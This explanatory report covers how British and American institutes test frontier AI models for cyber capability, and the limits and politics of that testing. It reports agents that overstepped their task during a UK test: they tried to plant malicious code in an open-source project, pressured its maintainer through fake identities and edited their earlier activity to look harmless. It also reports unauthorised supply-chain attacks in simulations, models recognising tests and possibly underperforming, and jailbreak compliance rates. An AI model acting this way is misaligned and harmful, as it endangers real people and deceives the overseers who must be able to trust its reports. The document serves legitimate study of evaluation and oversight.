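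AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same performance. AISI also regards the results as a minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and AISI has not yet tried other companies' models on the network.

AISI has tested both what GPT-6 Astra can do and what it does without instructions. In September 2026, AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software or services the target relies on.

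### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

The gap between closed and open-weight models determines how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills and use it without a developer monitoring them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

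AISI reached this estimate by testing two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. AISI then ran the models ten times on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than the headline range suggests. It fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking in its time. But a full run cost only about $1.19 at the developer's prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5. The safeguards on both open-weight models did little to hinder the tests. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.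 It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

CAISI has measured a broader gap. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking, and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference, as a selection of CAISI's scores shows:

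| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Hacking puzzles chosen by CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software, unpublished CAISI test | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek nearly kept up on the first two, which are well-known public tests, but fell well behind on the other three. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those that made the Chinese model look weak.

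CAISI combines such scores with item response theory, the statistical method described earlier. It models the chance that a model solves a task as

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the method's S-shaped curve. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's rescaled version, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, and every 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

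CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, also covered security. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later found a similar problem in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, but mostly in Chinese. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English.

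The American government had a political interest in these results. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the first report by saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI has also published evidence that does not support that message. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

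The two institutes tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

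UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. One success in ten is weak evidence of a trend, because the true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes still concluded from it that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

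### Warnings are the best-documented effect

Government tests have so far led most clearly to advice for possible victims. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the Mythos Preview result in April had also prompted a letter to business leaders.

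Other warnings are harder to trace to a particular test. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The extra fixes may have helped prevent such a rise, but companies had reasons besides the warning to issue them quickly, including their own use of AI to find flaws.

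The British government has also begun to try out frontier models for defending its own systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of what these models can do. The results have informed at least one public programme, although officials might have started it without them.

### Fixes and restricted releases

Evidence that tests changed a product comes mostly from the companies and institutes themselves. OpenAI told The Guardian that after AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber requests and added vetting for customers who wanted broader access. Thesis9 found that this account matched the system card, the document on the model's abilities and risks that OpenAI published on 17 November. According to the card, OpenAI reserves a version with fewer refusals for approved security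 users.

That establishes the order of events but not the cause. AISI ran the Zero Energy test of this model from 10 to 13 November, which left OpenAI only four days before it published the card. The safeguards were off during the test, so the result could show why the model needed strong safeguards but not where the existing ones were weak. OpenAI had also rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", the highest level under its own rules. AISI's results supported that rating, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have chosen weaker protections without those results.

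It is also unclear whether government testing led OpenAI to offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, only to vetted experts in the spring. Computing reported the restriction alongside AISI's findings on Mythos Preview, but did not say that the findings had led to it.

There is better evidence that testing changed AISI's own practice. On 28 July 2026 the institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised and potentially harmful action against real people during a cyber test. AISI had given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. AISI disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations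 and the work still to do. The models in the Zero Energy test had no internet access.

### Has a government test stopped a release?

China's regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until its answers satisfy officials. Elsewhere, no government test is publicly known to have stopped a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra after the model had broken into AISI's hardest network on every attempt, though the launched version had safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. Moonshot had said it would publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still released the weights, according to TechInformed, a technology news site.

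A company could have postponed a launch after a private warning without outsiders knowing, because neither the institutes nor the companies have to disclose such a delay. To show that a test had this effect, they would need to publish the planned release date, the finding and the change that followed, and they have not published all three for any of the evaluations described here.

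## How far can a government test be relied on?

The Zero Energy tests proved that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into that network. They did not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, never could.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model succeeds at a task in a test, the testers learn that it can do at least that much. A failure does not establish the most the model can do, because the testers would have to rule out every other way of getting a better result. A model that succeeds in a test may still fail in a different setting.

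Some arithmetic shows how little a few failures prove. Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row and each attempt is independent. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred failures with a rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also applies only to the task and conditions that the testers chose.

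### Too little time or effort

In June 2026 the non-profit METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a minimal set of tests before its release. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR (2026) had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, for ten business days. The experts who drafted the EU's Code suggest at least 20 for most evaluations.

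Short tests tend to understate what a model can do, as AISI found when two weeks of extra work on the software around one model raised its cyber score. Longer access would help, and if a developer won't grant it, officials can add a safety margin when they interpret the score. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, because testers can't know how much more work would raise the score until they do it.

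### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR would have needed harder tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name.

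Harder tests take months to build and, like Zero Energy, may not last.

Evaluators can also use evidence from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This covered far more than 38 tasks could, but it made METR's assessment depend on the company's candour and the quality of its internal tests. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. A government institute that runs out of hard tests would face the same choice between weak evidence of its own and better evidence from the developer.

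### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test assumes that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A model that detects the test could be more careful than usual or hide an ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which the ability to spot tests grew with model size. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Another team found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

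A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished internally between evaluation and real use. Testers who only search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested could therefore miss much of the problem. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the company was over test awareness, which METR thought might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment.

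One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. EvalDetectBench works with any test written for AISI's Inspect software and measures how easily models identify it as a test, so an institute can find its least convincing tests and rewrite them. Another remedy is to change the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved as it did with real users. The method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests without being deliberately trained to. It also requires white-box access, which the European Commission can demand but AISI can only request.

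### The model may change after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and filters. Developers update all of these, and a new tool can give an unchanged model abilities it lacked when the institute tested it.

Safeguards can also have faults that nobody notices. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons, so the company revised its earlier risk rating. If officials had tested the filters only in working order, they would have been falsely confident in them during those months.

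Repeating tests after every substantial change and checking the safeguards on the product customers use would help. Both require staff, and the institutes already struggle to keep up with new releases. Outside reviews are even slower. METR published its review of the risk from Anthropic's July models in late October, after the company had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Risks that come before the release test

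A pre-release test comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model overall in mid-July was "Model 2", which it used only internally.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a developer can easily miss such harm. The company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet after they had been told they had no access to it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

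Outsiders have begun to examine internal use directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered only one month.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's August report but rejected much of its argument. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" six months earlier.

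Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. But it acknowledged that hidden abilities and awareness of being tested might be more common than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also received written answers and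 interviewed staff.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on how well Anthropic had trained them or could contain them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

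Limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. If Anthropic had shown that its models were aligned, this might have had some bearing on their successors, but a finding that they were too weak to do much harm no longer applies once the company trains a stronger model. METR (2026) had made a similar judgement in May, agreeing that the risk from automated research was very low but considering Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

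METR reached a more specific finding when it had more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews covered different risks, so the difference in their findings may not be due to access alone.

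春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October six staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, had almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but they could still influence which questions it asks. However candid METR is, it also has no right to continue the arrangement. Government institutes recruit from AI companies too, though their staff do not depend on a developer for office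 space.

### When a test put the public at risk

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two of its simulated networks, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that in ten of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a higher rate for Mythos 5 alone, which overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

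In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, although the formula above assumes they were.

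AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need this instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents with correct instructions also overstepped. General security monitoring raised the alarm, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

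In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to examine whether Mythos 5 thought its victims were real. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

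Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until someone can separate the two explanations, the improvement is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI announced that it could resume most evaluation work, although some security work remained.

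Switching off filters and supplying realistic tools makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. An agent without internet access is safer to test, but it may score lower than a real attacker's agent would. In the Zero Energy tests, the strongest models succeeded without internet access, so a test with tighter controls can still reveal a dangerous ability.

### What a good result allows an official to say

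Suppose an institute tests a new model 20 times on a simulated attack and the model fails every time. An official can then say that this version, with the tools and computation it had, did not complete the attack, and that its success rate under those conditions is probably below 14%. This conclusion is more reliable if the same test has detected the ability in other models, which shows that the test can detect it.

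A finding that a new model does no better than one already on sale can be more reliable than an absolute claim about what the new model can do, because hurried testing or clumsy tools may have held both back to a similar degree. The comparison fails if both models score near the test's maximum, or if one recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

If a model fails in twenty attempts at hacking, the official still cannot say that it is safe. Those failures are not evidence about biological weapons, how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring, what it did inside the company before the test, or what an updated version could do. If the official's confidence depends on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, the official should state that reason and the date of the test, so that nobody applies the statement to a stronger model.

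## What does the United States federal government now do to test frontier models?

No federal statute requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model. American officials test models under voluntary agreements with the companies, as their British counterparts do. An executive order in June 2026 added a separate review of models' hacking abilities. In September, six companies promised President Trump that they would check their own models and bring in outside auditors.

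### CAISI: a safety institute under new names

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its name changed again in autumn 2026 to include "Super Intelligence", the phrase that Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

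Early in Trump's term, the centre looked likely to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. But it kept testing models, including DeepSeek's, and asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. In spring 2026 its director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left after four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall replaced him.

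The centre's purpose is now more commercial and strategic. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. Its agreements with developers are also meant to help the government understand how American AI compares with that of other countries, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

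OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the announcement to August 2024, under Biden. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that they continue under updated memoranda of understanding, which are not normally binding. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

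The agreements let CAISI test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it does not say how often or how long testers normally have with a model.

CAISI can also draw on knowledge that few companies have. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several government agencies. The taskforce's evaluators can take part in the tests, and its experts regularly give feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI's findings can lead a company to improve its product, but any such changes are voluntary.

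### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news reports said the administration was considering an order on AI and cybersecurity that might include government clearance of new models. The White House withdrew one version on 21 May and began revising it towards voluntary sharing, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), which relied on CBS News. Reports at the time mentioned lobbying calls from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump adviser David Sacks, but the White House had not confirmed them. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft.

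Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the rules on frontier models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a procedure for sharing models. The lead officials are the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

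The officials must first develop a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

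An American developer has to ask whether its model is covered because the benchmark is classified, whereas providers can calculate whether a model reaches the EU's compute threshold. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A capability test can cover a model that became good at hacking with little computation and exclude a much larger model that is poor at it. A model with worrying biological knowledge but ordinary cyber skills would not be covered.

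The order then calls for a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can also give officials access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early.

Under the order, the developer provides this access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release. News reports often misstate this timing. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes up to 30 days of vetting before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also describes previews before models reach the public.

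Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and release it to the public on 1 April. The order counts government access back from the partner release, so a full 30 days would start on 30 January, and officials would have the model before any partner did. If the 30 days ran back from the public release instead, access would start on 2 March, a day after the partners received the model. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company could offer five days and still take part. The order also sets no waiting period between the partner and public releases.

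The order's other provisions help to explain why the partners matter. Section 2 directs officials to help federal, state and local bodies obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Operators of essential services, such as small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas, are also to receive this help. The section also tells the treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, defenders who get it first have some time to repair their systems before attackers can use it.

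Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining.

The White House finished the framework by the deadline, an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The tests assess what frontier models could do in an attack, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

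Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give details of its testing framework only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the details were still unpublished. Outsiders can therefore read the president's order but not the terms on which companies now hand over their models.

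### Four layers of control

The June order concerns what the government can learn about a model, while the accord of 29 September concerns how companies check themselves. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

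Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in turn:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
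2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Each layer could have helped with the break-ins that Anthropic found only by searching old transcripts. Good controls would have detected the models' internet connection during the tests. An internal team could have checked those controls beforehand by deliberately misconfiguring a harmless test and seeing whether anyone noticed. An outside auditor could have repeated the exercise without relying on the team's account. The board committee could have asked why a break-in in January had gone unnoticed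 until August. Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The accord covers more risks than the June order because it includes biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. It also applies during training, when the developer may be the only one who knows what the model can do. But none of the four layers involves a government tester. The company runs the first two layers, hires the auditor for the third and appoints the directors for the fourth.

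The accord also involves a different group of companies from CAISI's agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have joined both. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI described in May.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

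That day Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He named no members. Five days later he announced a task force of government officials.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs this Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. That chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of three vice-chairs, with Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, and Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*,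 2026).

An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The Force had not yet held an official meeting, but its leaders responded by publicly warning every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning did not create a legal duty to report.

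At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That began a 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes three pieces of work:

- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.
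- Michael is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.
- The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability".

The Force coordinates policy, and none of these tasks involves testing a model. The testers are at CAISI and the agencies named in the June order. The reporting system could still improve tests, because evaluators who learn how one model misbehaved inside a company will know what to look for in the next. According to a White House account of the October meeting, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

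Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body writes rules for its own members and checks whether they follow them. It could turn the accord's general promises into common standards, so that the six companies would not each have to interpret those promises for themselves.

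### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the Force's leaders met the six companies and agreed some, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord. The White House published the commitments that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in the place of xAI:

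| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

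It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. The other commitments are harder to check. Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", which could be demanding or trivial, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on the last permitted day would have about six weeks before the Force's 120 days run out, which is enough time to examine how a company's controls are designed but probably not how well they work over time.

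The order of the deadlines is also a little awkward. Auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, but they may arrive a month before the company must have minimum standards for those controls. They could use that month to criticise the draft standards, if the company shares them.

### Do companies wait for federal clearance?

At least twice in June 2026, a company kept a frontier model from most customers until the administration approved wider access. The government had used a legal power in one case and made a request in the other.

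Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June without waiting. Mythos 5 was its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as a safer version of it. A few days later, a federal directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline to comply, possibly because it had no reliable way to separate American users from foreign ones.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, supposedly the safer model, remained offline. On 30 June, after a national security review, the Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on both models, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

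The restrictions rested on the Commerce Department's power to control exports, not on the June order. That power can cover a foreigner's use of American technology as well as shipments abroad. The order's clause against compulsory licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The government can therefore accurately describe its testing framework as voluntary and still use a different power to force a company to withdraw a model.

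OpenAI's case came closer to clearance before release. On 26 June it said it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, and that only customers the administration approved could use it. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 approved customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information that McNeal cites in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

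O'Brien mentions no legal order against OpenAI, and the framework under the June order was not yet finished. But the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could harm the company. It accepted the limited release as a temporary step towards wider availability "in the coming weeks" and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also said that the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but acknowledged possible unforeseen risks, especially when users combined the model with other tools.

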